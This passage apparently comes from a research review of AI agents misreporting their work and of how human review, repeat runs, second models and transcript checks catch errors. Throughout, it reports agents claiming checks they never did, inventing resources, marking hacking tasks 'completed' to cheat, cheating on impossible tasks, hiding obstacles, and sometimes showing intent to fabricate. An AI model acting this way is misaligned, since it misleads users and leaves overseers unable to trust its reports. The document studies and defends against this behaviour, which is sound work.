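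Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that o3 treated a nonexistent contact list of 93 people as real. The other agents accepted this without checking, and each spent more than eight hours searching for the list. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, says that Village agents cheated in a hacking exercise by simply setting its tasks to "completed". Similarly, an agent asked to tick off each state as it checks the figures could tick all 50 without checking them.

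Not all the agents behaved like this. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote seven e-mails, all truthful, and by the end of 2025 GPT-5.2 had not shown o3's habit of inventing resources. Tekofsky found the later agents generally more truthful. But all of these models are now old, and the Village ran only one copy of each, with its own accumulated memory, so another copy might have behaved differently.

### What the AI companies measure

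AI companies publish a system card with each major model, describing the tests they ran on it. These cards now cover models' false reports about their own work. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" as a kind of misbehaviour in coding sessions.

The newest cards are from November 2026. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that the two GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to "omit known obstacles when reporting their work". This is a form of silent omission, and it increased even though the newer models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows that Anthropic's latest card has separate parts on impossible tasks and on honesty.

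Earlier Anthropic cards suggest large improvements. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites a test in which the new model wrote dishonest summaries of code in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Fable 5 overclaimed in 39% of its runs on OverclaimBench. Both results can be right because the tests used different tasks. A model may describe code honestly and still exaggerate how many files it read in a long review.

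Impossible tasks are a useful test because the agent must either admit it can't do them or cheat. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, includes some that the agent attempted by clicking through programs on a screen, which is the closest of these measures to web work. Mythos Preview cheated on 13.3% of them, and on 3.8% when the prompt told it not to. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 24.0% without that instruction and 31.6% with it, so a warning in the prompt doesn't always help.

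Anthropic's results from everyday use look less favourable. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), the company's review of 886 internal sessions with Mythos 5 found six recurring kinds of failure. The model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is "less honest under pressure" than other recent Claude models. It more often follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false, which is a different problem from exaggerating its own work unprompted.

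The companies' scores also call for caution. Models increasingly recognise tests, and cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that this recognition shaped a choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic doesn't estimate how much this changed the results, or in which direction. OpenAI revised some of its alignment tests in September 2026, so scores from before and after may not be comparable. Ryan Greenblatt writes in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved considerably worse in practice than their system cards had suggested.

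### Why agents overclaim

The leading explanation is that training rewards the appearance of success. During reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the results, and the model becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. If the grader sees only the final report, an agent that checked 12 of the 50 states but claims to have checked all 50 will probably score higher than one that did the same work and reports it accurately. On a short task, an agent can earn the high score by doing the work, but on a long one, claiming to have done it takes much less work.

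Smyth and colleagues consider two versions of this explanation. In one, training directly rewarded false reports because the grader couldn't tell them from true ones. In the other, the training tasks were so easy that the model always did what it reported. It never had to learn the difference between finishing a task and saying it had finished, which appears only on harder tasks.

Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. Nobody outside the companies can check whether the same happened with the newer models, and Smyth and colleagues did not themselves test the effect of training.

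Training may also encourage agents to do less work. Aditya Singhal, a scientist at Amazon, told Nolan that human graders used to favour long answers, which made models wordy and expensive. Developers then rewarded brevity, but if they reward it too much, models start to leave out work. This would explain why an agent opens 11 files instead of 80, but not why it claims to have opened 80.

Some evidence doesn't fit the idea that agents are trying to look successful. A post on the forum LessWrong, *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, points out that the behaviour persists even when it plainly fails to please users. Its author can easily get Claude Opus to acknowledge that users dislike such reports, but can hardly ever get it to stop producing them. A model pursuing the user's approval should adapt, so this suggests a habit left over from training more than a goal.

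Advani's AppWorld results also don't fully fit the explanation that agents overclaim because honest success on hard tasks would take too much effort. If that were the reason, false claims of success should make up a larger share of failures on harder tasks, but their share fell from 88.2% on the easiest tasks to 70.1% on the hardest. On the easy tasks, agents often made a few requests and then declared success, which looks more like carelessness than a response to difficulty.

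A second explanation is lost context. An agent can't report accurately on steps that have dropped out of its memory, which seems to be what happened with o3's placeholders. But lost context can't explain most of the OverclaimBench results, because all the files would have fitted in the context window. Claude Opus 4.1's memory also contained both Heifer's rejection and the claim that the charity had approved the tool. Tang and colleagues attributed only about 4% of all the problems in their study to lost context, though they couldn't determine the cause of nearly half the misreporting cases.

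The third explanation applies when an agent delegates parts of the work to other agents, called subagents. If a subagent reports that it has checked the southern states, the main agent may repeat this to the user without looking at what the subagent did. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges in its card for Opus 5 that the model can do this.

In another 1,200 runs, the researchers tested the effect of delegation by either requiring six Claude and GPT models to use subagents or prohibiting it. The models touched every file more often with subagents. But when they missed some, the Claude models were more likely to mislead the user with subagents than without, and the GPT models did so nearly every time in both conditions. With subagents, each model failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of its incomplete reviews. Passing on unchecked claims may add to the problem, but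 agents also mislead users when they work alone.

### Is it lying?

A lie is usually a statement that the speaker knows is false and makes in order to deceive. The argument for calling agents' false reports lies is that agents often have the contradicting evidence in their context, and that the errors tend to make them look better. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Nolan that recent models show an increased tendency to "cheat, lie, and scheme to achieve a goal".

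After the episode with the e-mails, Tekofsky's team reviewed 109,000 summaries of the Village agents' reasoning. In 64 cases, an agent stated an intention to make something up and then did so, for example by reporting a made-up web address or an action it had never taken.

The argument against deliberate deception is that the 64 cases make up less than 0.1% of the summaries, while false claims were common. The reasoning behind the e-mails contained no plan to deceive. Tekofsky suggests that the models held two contradictory beliefs without noticing, as Opus 4.1 did with its rejection and its "validated" tool. Many of the false claims that Yang and colleagues collected look like ordinary mistakes. For example, one agent reported that a to-do list had grown from 6 items to 14 when it had grown to 10, an error with no obvious benefit to the agent.

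An agent may intend to deceive even if its written reasoning doesn't say so, since models don't write down everything that affects their behaviour. *Section 4a*, another summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports that researchers who examined the model's internal activity regularly found signs of concealment while it was breaking rules, even when its written reasoning contained none. It isn't clear that the same holds when an agent says it read a file it never opened.

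The evidence therefore supports calling a few cases "lying", but most remain unsettled. OverclaimBench compares agents' statements with their actions, which doesn't require knowing whether they lied. A false claim about the 38 unchecked states does the analyst the same damage whether or not the agent lied, but the cause matters to anyone trying to prevent such claims. Better notes can help an agent that has forgotten what it did, but they won't help much if it has the right information and reports something else.

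### Has training for honest admission worked?

OpenAI has tried to train its models not to make false claims about their work. According to Smyth and colleagues, the company gave models tasks they couldn't complete, rewarded them for admitting it, and reported that this reduced the false claims it had seen in o3. On OverclaimBench, the GPT-5.6 models, which were released later, claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs and misled the user in 93.6%, more than any other company's models.

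This doesn't prove that the training failed, because the researchers had no version of GPT-5.6 without it, and such a version might have done even worse. The tasks also differ, and a model may learn to say "this file doesn't exist" when it can't do the work without learning to say "I stopped after 12 states" when it could have gone on. Smyth and colleagues also cite research in which safety training removed misbehaviour in chat-like tests but not in tests where the model acted as an agent.

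Anthropic's figures are more encouraging, since Fable 5 wrote dishonest code summaries far less often than Sonnet 4.6. Opus 5 also had the highest share of honest admissions on OverclaimBench, although it still misled the user in 59% of its incomplete runs. We don't know how much training for honesty contributed to these results, because the models also differ in many other ways. A newer model can also do worse than its predecessor, as GPT-6.2 omitted obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra.

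To find out what works, researchers would have to train the same model with and without rewards for honest admission, then test both versions on long tasks that they could finish but might not. Smyth and colleagues argue that such tests should compare the final report with the full transcript. A grader that sees only the report can't tell an agent that checked 50 states from one that checked 12.

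## How well do people catch an agent's mistakes?

An agent's report is a poor guide to its work, so people have to supervise the work itself, and they are only moderately good at it. In experiments, reviewers found between 37% and 72% of the errors in a spreadsheet on average, and people who approved an agent's actions one by one caught far fewer. Yet in a study of 86 AI systems in use, cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 74% of the systems relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

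### Four ways to supervise an agent

Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that software developers set limits before an agent starts, plan the work with it, monitor it as it runs and review what it has done. Someone who uses a finished product can usually approve a plan, approve each action, watch and take over, or review the result. Each of these can reveal different faults in the 50-state task:

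| Form of supervision | Faults it can reveal | Faults it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the plan | The agent intends to rank total income instead of income per person | The agent later reads the wrong row |
| Approving each action | The agent wants to open an unofficial website or overwrite a file | The file it downloads is for 2018 instead of 2019 |
| Watching and taking over | The agent downloads the same file repeatedly or stops halfway down a table | A script drops Alaska and Hawaii |
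| Reviewing the finished workbook | A state is missing, or the growth formula divides by the new value | A figure comes from an outdated release |

A plan shows only what the agent intends to do. "Download personal income for 2019 and 2024" looks fine even if the agent then takes the two years from different releases. People may also approve plans that are already wrong. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people supervised agents on six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight, and often put too much trust in plans that only seemed plausible.

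The agent may not follow the plan either. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,623 accounts of failures from Reddit posts about AI agents. In 11.5% of them, the agent had departed from the expected course, such as a plan the user had approved. This is a share of complaints, so it doesn't show how often agents do this.

A person can approve an agent's action without confirming that it is correct. Clicking "Download" is harmless whether the menu beside it is set to 2018 or 2019, so a person may approve the click even if the year is wrong. A request to run a script called `growth.py` doesn't show which columns the script uses. The request can also come too late. In the broadband-map study, an agent asked for permission after it had already clicked.

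People watching an agent work are best at catching mistakes that are visible on the screen. According to *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), people stepped in when an agent selected the wrong element, got stuck in a loop or overlooked a stated requirement, such as a price limit. But someone who watches the whole run can't do much else.

### Approving one prompt after another

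Approval prompts are meant to keep users in control, but too many of them can weaken that control. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve many actions stop paying close attention to them. Nearly every action they are asked to approve is harmless, so users who approve without reading are rarely wrong and have little reason to start reading.

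Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The share who blocked it was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

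The 13.6% may be lower than the rate among ordinary users. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, and Anthropic published the result to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check. But the testers also blocked fewer commands later in a session. Their stakes were the same throughout, so low stakes don't explain the decline, and fatigue is a likely reason.

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, which suggests that they read plans more closely, although there is also more in a plan to disagree with.

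Many users skip some or all permission prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% have at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude not to ask again about a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. In earlier Anthropic measurements reported by The Decoder, new users let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. These experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to watch the agent more instead of approving each action, which helps only with mistakes they can see.

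Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) decided how closely to watch an agent based on the risk, how much they trusted the agent, how much time they had and how tired they were.

Many prompts don't contain the information a user needs, so reading them all carefully wouldn't solve the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. The testers in Anthropic's experiment were shown the dangerous command, but in the 50-state task, a prompt would seldom show that the agent had chosen the wrong year.

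### Comparing figures with their source

The experiment most like checking the 50-state table is in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and modelled the errors on those that language models make. Each participant saw ten tables, one at a time, with the suggested figure and the rules for a correct one on the same screen.

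| Error in the suggested figure | Share caught | Equivalent in the 50-state task |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% | $294 billion instead of $249 billion |
| Right table, but wrong year or type of emissions | About 77% | The 2023 figure in the 2024 column |
| A figure that breaks the definition | 31% | Wages instead of total personal income |

Participants usually noticed when a number didn't match the table, but they did much worse when they had to understand what the number meant. They also rejected correct figures. Only 21% accepted a correct figure for BlackBerry, because doing so required knowing that companies can count emissions from electricity in two ways. The experiment used only ten tables, so one confusing table can change these rates a great deal.

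A reviewer who catches 77% of errors will seldom catch them all. If the 50-state table has ten wrong figures and the reviewer has an independent 77% chance of catching each, an average of 2.3 errors will remain, and the chance of catching all ten is 7%. The review raises the share of correct cells from 95% to nearly 99%, but the ranking will probably still contain an error.

The researchers also tested what affects the reviewers:

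- Half the participants had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures and let more errors through, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy hardly changed.
- A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference. It was only £0.75, so a larger one might have worked.
- It also made no difference whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong. Three good answers don't seem to be enough to make people careless, though 50 harmless prompts may be.
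- People with a more negative view of AI were more accurate. They missed fewer errors, although they also rejected more correct figures.

An analyst might do better than these participants, who were paid a small fixed amount to check tables they had no interest in. But the participants already had the right table on the screen, while a reviewer of the 50-state workbook would first have to find it.

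### Searching a spreadsheet for errors

Researchers have studied human review of spreadsheets for decades, typically by planting errors in a workbook and asking people to find them. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) gave 60 students a spreadsheet with eight planted errors, which they inspected alone and then in groups of three. In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, Bishop and McDaid (2008) asked 13 professionals and 34 students to correct 42 planted errors. Warren Anderson's 2004 experiment had 65 participants, who averaged nearly seven years of spreadsheet experience.

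Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, which also reports Anderson's results, therefore used spreadsheets containing 97 errors that other students had made by accident.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Kind of error | Found alone | Found by groups of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panko | Students | Planted | 63% | 83% |
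| Anderson | Experienced users | Planted | 37% | – |
| Bishop and McDaid | Students | Planted | 58% (corrected) | 81% (simulated) |
| Bishop and McDaid | Professionals | Planted | 72% (corrected) | – |
| The 97 accidental errors | Students | Accidental | 56% | – |

These people knew they were checking for errors. Most reviewers at work probably do less, and just look over the sheet to see whether the numbers seem reasonable. Panko (2007), in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, calls this a good way to begin but found no evidence that it removes many errors or even catches the most serious ones.

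Panko's groups of three found 83% of the errors, less than the 95% expected if each reviewer had an independent 63% chance of finding any error. The members must often have missed the same errors. The group meetings uncovered no errors that members hadn't already found alone, and one group lost an error from its list. Three colleagues can therefore check a workbook separately and merge their lists without a meeting.

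The accidental errors suggest that agents' mistakes may be especially hard to find. Reviewers found 69% of the execution errors, in which the author had the right formula in mind but entered it wrongly, but only 48% of the planning errors, in which the author had the wrong formula in mind. Most of the errors in the strongest agents' workbooks come from misreading the task or poor judgement, which are much like planning errors. For example, a formula that divides by the 2024 population in both years is valid, so a reviewer can recognise the mistake only by knowing what the analyst wanted.

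Detection also varied by type of error within Anderson's experiment. People noticed a missing variable 58% of the time but a number stored as text only 15% of the time. A number stored as text looks normal, but Excel leaves it out of column totals.

Bishop and McDaid recorded every cell that their participants selected. Participants who inspected more cells corrected more errors, and coverage accounted for about 64% of the variation in results. But reviewers can look at a cell and still miss its error. One formula was set to flag overspending above 7,000, although the instructions on the sheet gave a limit of 70,000. Nearly all the professionals checked it twice, but only 38% corrected it, compared with 58% of the students. The researchers suggest that the professionals understood the logic so easily that they didn't look closely at the number.

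Even when people notice an error, they may not fix it correctly. When a formula took a value from the wrong cell on another sheet, 38% of the professionals corrected it properly, while 46% noticed the problem but corrected it wrongly.

### Checking what a browser agent did

The most direct evidence on web tasks comes from three small studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026). The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft browser agent that shows screenshots and a description of each step. People can edit its plan, approve important actions and take over the browser.

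In the first study, 12 employees of a technology company supervised three tasks at once. Working with the agent, they got one of nine completed pizza orders and five of ten lists of tuna recipes wrong. They also got the wrong answer in ten of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The researchers chose tasks on which the agent sometimes failed, so these rates aren't typical.

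In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three got the right answer. In the wrong pizza order, the log falsely listed three items as added to the cart, which contained only two. The participant read the log and believed it.

Participants found the agent's long record of steps tiring and repetitive. Many looked mainly at the final answer or investigated only if something seemed unlikely. One saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but trusted it anyway. Eight of the 12 said they wanted to do other things while the agent worked, but a run was harder to understand when they returned to it later.

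### Why people miss the errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes evidence of it in several settings, including medical diagnosis, but adds that the bias's strength depends on the task, the interface and who is accountable.

Automation bias may be weaker among people doing their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. In all four that didn't find it, the participants were experts doing something close to their real jobs. An analyst who will publish the ranking may therefore be more likely to catch errors than the online workers in these experiments.

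Experts can miss obvious errors in a polished product. *Hallucinations in AI Analytics* describes an online show in which four chart specialists each redesigned the same chart about workers and retirees. One of them used Claude Code to build an attractive dashboard. Its headline figure was the "peak worker surplus", the widest gap between the chart's two lines, which the dashboard placed in 2008.

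The headline figure came from a wrong subtraction, and the year was wrong too. The gap was 2.4 million in 2008 but 5.1 million in 2001, a difference anyone could see by looking at the lines. The specialists missed both errors through several versions of the dashboard and a discussion of how impressive it was. They found the subtraction error only after somebody at a later meeting asked whether the dashboard might contain errors, and one of them found the wrong year while writing about the subtraction error.

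The author says the styling impressed everyone so much that nobody checked the numbers. Claude had also hard-coded the figures into the page, so each new version repeated them. This is a single case, and people miss errors in charts made by other people too. But an agent can now give a first draft the polish that used to suggest hours of careful work. A 50-state ranking with a neat map and bold headline may get less scrutiny than a plain table with the same numbers.

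A sensible-looking process can reassure people in the same way. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 people to judge whether a browser agent's finished answers were right. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's steps seemed reasonable. An agent that visits the statistics agency's website, downloads a table and calculates growth has followed a reasonable process even if it picked the wrong release.

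Reviewers may also run the wrong checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They were confident but missed errors that produced no warning, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. Similarly, an analyst might check that the workbook has 50 rows and no error codes, which would not detect an outdated income figure.

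The hardest errors to notice may also be the most serious. Mittal and colleagues showed 73 experienced users descriptions of different failures, and the failures users rated most severe were also the ones they thought were hardest to notice. Users who had experienced a failure themselves thought it was easier to notice than other users did, so reviewers may get better at recognising particular mistakes with experience. These are opinions, though, and the study didn't test whether anyone could spot the failures.

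*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that supervising agents may make people worse at supervising them in the long run, because people who only supervise lose the skills they need for it. For example, an analyst who has never built the table by hand may not know that the agency revises its past figures.

### Do better designs help?

People supervise agents poorly with today's products, but they might do better with a different design. A product could ask fewer questions, save them for choices that matter, show the source of each figure and mark anything uncertain. In the 50-state task, one question about which release to use would help more than 50 requests for permission to open a page. People reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of its permission requests, which fits this idea but doesn't show that they reject the right plans.

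In the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants saw one of three summaries of the agent's work: a flowchart of its steps, a text with links to evidence, or a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the list. Each summary came with different tasks, so some of the difference may be due to the tasks.

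For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the list. It marked each requirement as met, contradicted or unknown, with a link to the relevant screenshot and website. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one, and half the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
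| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The second row is derived from the published averages. People caught no more errors with the new display than with the ordinary one. Their accuracy was slightly higher only because they accepted two right answers that people had rejected with the ordinary display. People who found an error found it faster with the new display, but those who missed one were more confident in the wrong answer.

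The display's green ticks may have contributed to this. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's own account, so requirements the agent falsely claimed to have met also got ticks. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Participants could also use the web to redo the tasks, which may have reduced the difference between the displays.

In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) tried involving people earlier. Their Excel agent, PISTA, pauses whenever it changes data or makes a choice that affects later steps. It explains each step, shows the formula and the cells it reads, and lets the user correct that step without restarting the task. Before it begins, it lists decisions the user may want to make, such as how to handle missing values.

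Sixteen people used PISTA for one task and an otherwise identical agent without these features for another. With PISTA, they explained the agent's work in more detail and felt more in control. Sessions averaged 2.12 identified problems with PISTA and 1.75 without it, although these figures include problems that the software pointed out. The results were hardly better. Participants met 53% of the task's requirements with PISTA and 50% without it.

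The researchers conclude that people have to take part in the agent's decisions as it makes them, because reviewing the result isn't enough. Their experiment gives stronger evidence that this helps people understand the work than that it makes the work more accurate. PISTA also increased trust, and one participant said that this made thorough checking feel less necessary. If an agent explains its work clearly but chooses the wrong data, that extra trust could do harm.

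Interfaces that require more effort might help people catch more errors, but people may not want to use them. Sabouri and colleagues cite an earlier study in which interfaces that made people think before accepting an AI's suggestion reduced overreliance. People preferred the less demanding interfaces, even though they performed worse with them.

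## Which checks find errors that reading the result does not?

To find an error that looks like a correct figure, a check has to bring in information that the workbook doesn't contain. The less that information depends on the agent, the less likely the check is to repeat the agent's mistake. From least to most independent, the main checks are:

| Check | What it can find in the 50-state task | What it can't find |
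|---|---|---|
| The agent's own checks and repeat runs | Error codes, missing rows, figures that change from run to run | A misreading the agent repeats every time |
| A second model | Mistakes that only the first model makes | Mistakes that both models make |
| Comparing the report with the transcript | A claim to have checked 50 states when the agent opened 12 | A wrong figure that the agent reports truthfully |
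| Recalculation | A wrong formula or a hard-coded result | A wrong input |
| Going back to the source | A figure for the wrong state, year or release | An error in the source itself |

### Running the task again

The checks that agents build into their workbooks are often so superficial that they pass even when the figures are wrong. Running the whole task again is more informative because it shows which figures change from run to run. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (Romanov, Bax and Niederer, 2026), seven models each extracted measurements, and the conditions they were made under, from 18 research articles about how calcium binds to a heart-muscle protein. Each model did this five times. On average, the models got 76.4% of the values right in all five runs, 4.4% wrong in all five, and 19.2% right in some runs and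 wrong in others.

Comparing runs can therefore reveal most of the values that a model sometimes gets wrong, but it may not reveal the 4.4%. Taking the majority answer from five runs mainly helped inconsistent models. Kimi K2.6 rose from an average of 82.5% in single runs to 89.0% with the majority answer, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at about 91%. In the 50-state task, a second run would reveal an agent that picks a different release each time, but not one that always picks the old release.

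### Why two models can agree on a wrong answer

An analyst could also give the task to a second model and compare the two tables. Suppose each table has ten wrong figures. If the errors are unrelated, they will mostly be in different cells, and the analyst can find nearly all of them by checking where the tables differ. But if both models took six of their ten wrong figures from the same outdated page, those six will match and seem confirmed.

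Models make the same mistakes much more often than they would by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

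Those models are now old, but newer ones share errors too. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. The models were right about 92% of the time on average. A majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time if their errors had been unrelated, but it was right only 93.3% of the time. All three models made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been unrelated.

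The researchers convert this overlap into an effective number of judges:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The three leading models had a *ρ* of 0.56, so their votes provided about as much information as those of 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges based on five small open models had a *ρ* of 0.21, which made them equivalent to 3.5 independent judges.

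Choosing leading models from different companies didn't make their errors more independent. Their errors were about as strongly correlated (0.42) as those of three Gemini models (0.40). Adding weaker open models did make the panel more independent, but the larger panel's majority was right slightly less often than the majority of GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. In a more extreme example from *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), models had to rank six electrodes by a measured property. Seven model configurations submitted the same ranking and four submitted its exact reverse, but neither ranking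 had any real relation to the measurements.

The amount of agreement needed to trust an answer depends on how widely the wrong answers scatter. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) works this out for repeated answers to one question. If the wrong answers are spread evenly over three alternatives, none of them can get more than a third of the votes, so any answer above a third must be right. With two alternatives, the threshold is half. If there is only one tempting misreading, even unanimous agreement doesn't show that the answer is right. "Income growth" has this problem because the obvious misreading is growth in total income, and two models could easily both choose it.

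Comparing models is still useful for finding cells to check. Romanov and colleagues used a human-made dataset as their answer key. Where nearly all the models disagreed with it, the researchers found several errors in the dataset, including a wrong conversion factor. An analyst can likewise check the cells where two tables differ, but shouldn't treat the matching cells as verified.

### Asking a second model to judge the work

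A second model can also inspect the finished workbook instead of repeating the task. Poeltl and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge for MBABench-2.0. It agreed with human experts on 96.4% of its 1,152 verdicts on 12 agent-built workbooks, but missed 11.1% of the violations the experts found. The published rates imply about 220 violations, of which the judge missed about 25. Overall agreement was still high because the workbooks met most of the criteria, and the judge wrongly reported a violation for only 1.82% of those.

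The judge seemed more reliable in an easier test, in which the researchers planted clear violations in correct workbooks. It missed only 3.4% of its chances to flag them. A company that tests its checker only on planted errors could overestimate how well it will catch real ones. Most of the judge's criteria concern how a workbook is built. To decide whether the answers were right, the researchers compared them with a list of correct answers, which an analyst with a new task doesn't have.

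Judges have more trouble checking facts scattered across the work. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026), one verifier was wrong in 5.9% of its checks on individual figures and, in a different set of tasks, in 20% of its checks on whether linked data matched.

Long recordings of computer use are harder still to judge. For *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) had people record themselves doing pairs of similar tasks, then swapped the instructions to create failures that looked like competent work. For example, a flawless download of 2018 data would be a failure if the request was for 2019. On the harder tasks, the best judge, GPT-5.5, rejected 90.0% of the mismatched recordings but accepted only 71.8% of the correct ones, so an analyst who relied on it would have to investigate more than a quarter of the correct runs. The researchers had selected these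 tasks because other models judged them badly. GPT-5.5 did much better on the easier tasks, averaging 92.6% across correct and mismatched recordings.

### Comparing the report with the transcript

Part of this comparison is counting, which needs no model. Smyth and colleagues counted the files an agent had touched, and an analyst with a transcript can similarly count the state pages an agent opened before it claimed to have checked all 50.

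Many claims take more interpretation to check than a count does. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which runs on GPT-6 Astra, to check them. It picks out each checkable claim in a work report, compares it with the records from before the report, and labels it faithful or unfaithful. They ran it on 419 reports from real coding sessions and scored 2,356 claims from 409 of them. For comparison, they gave the same model the same records and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

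| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: share of alarms that were justified | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Recall: share of unfaithful claims that set off an alarm | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| F1 for unfaithful claims | 88.9% | 67.9% |
| F1 for faithful claims | 97.2% | 92.9% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

F1 combines precision and recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims, so the faithful claims don't dominate just because there are more of them. Recall on the unfaithful claims is more informative for a user, since it shows that FaithDetector missed 13% of them.

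In one case, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but the list loaded more entries only when the user clicked a button. FaithDetector detected the discrepancy, but the simple request didn't. The same researchers designed the detector and labelled the claims, and they left out claims they couldn't settle from the records, so it may do worse elsewhere. It has also been tested only on coding reports.

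A person may need help finding the relevant steps in a long transcript. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that links each claim to the actions, files and checks behind it. In one example, an agent's first script for analysing hourly air-quality data failed, and the system linked that failure to the repair, the successful rerun and the tables behind the final claim. But a model draws these links, so they can be wrong or incomplete. The researchers present only two case studies and didn't measure whether reviewers find more errors with the system.

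Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the internal activity of three small open models to recognise runs in which the agent would falsely report that it had completed a task. The probe's F1 was about 0.79 to 0.80, compared with 0.70 to 0.77 for the best model judge, but the judges were old models. When the probe signalled a high risk, the system prompted the agent to review its evidence and correct its report. This reduced the share of misleading runs by 40.6 percentage points on average.

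Users of commercial products can't use such a probe because they can't see a model's internal activity. But they can add an instruction to report failures and limitations, which the study also tested. Without the probe, this instruction lowered the share of misleading runs from 57.9% to 37.7% for one model and from 73.6% to 33.1% for another.

None of these methods can detect an error when the agent accurately reports what it did, such as when it takes incomes from an out-of-date page and correctly cites that page.

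### Recalculating the result

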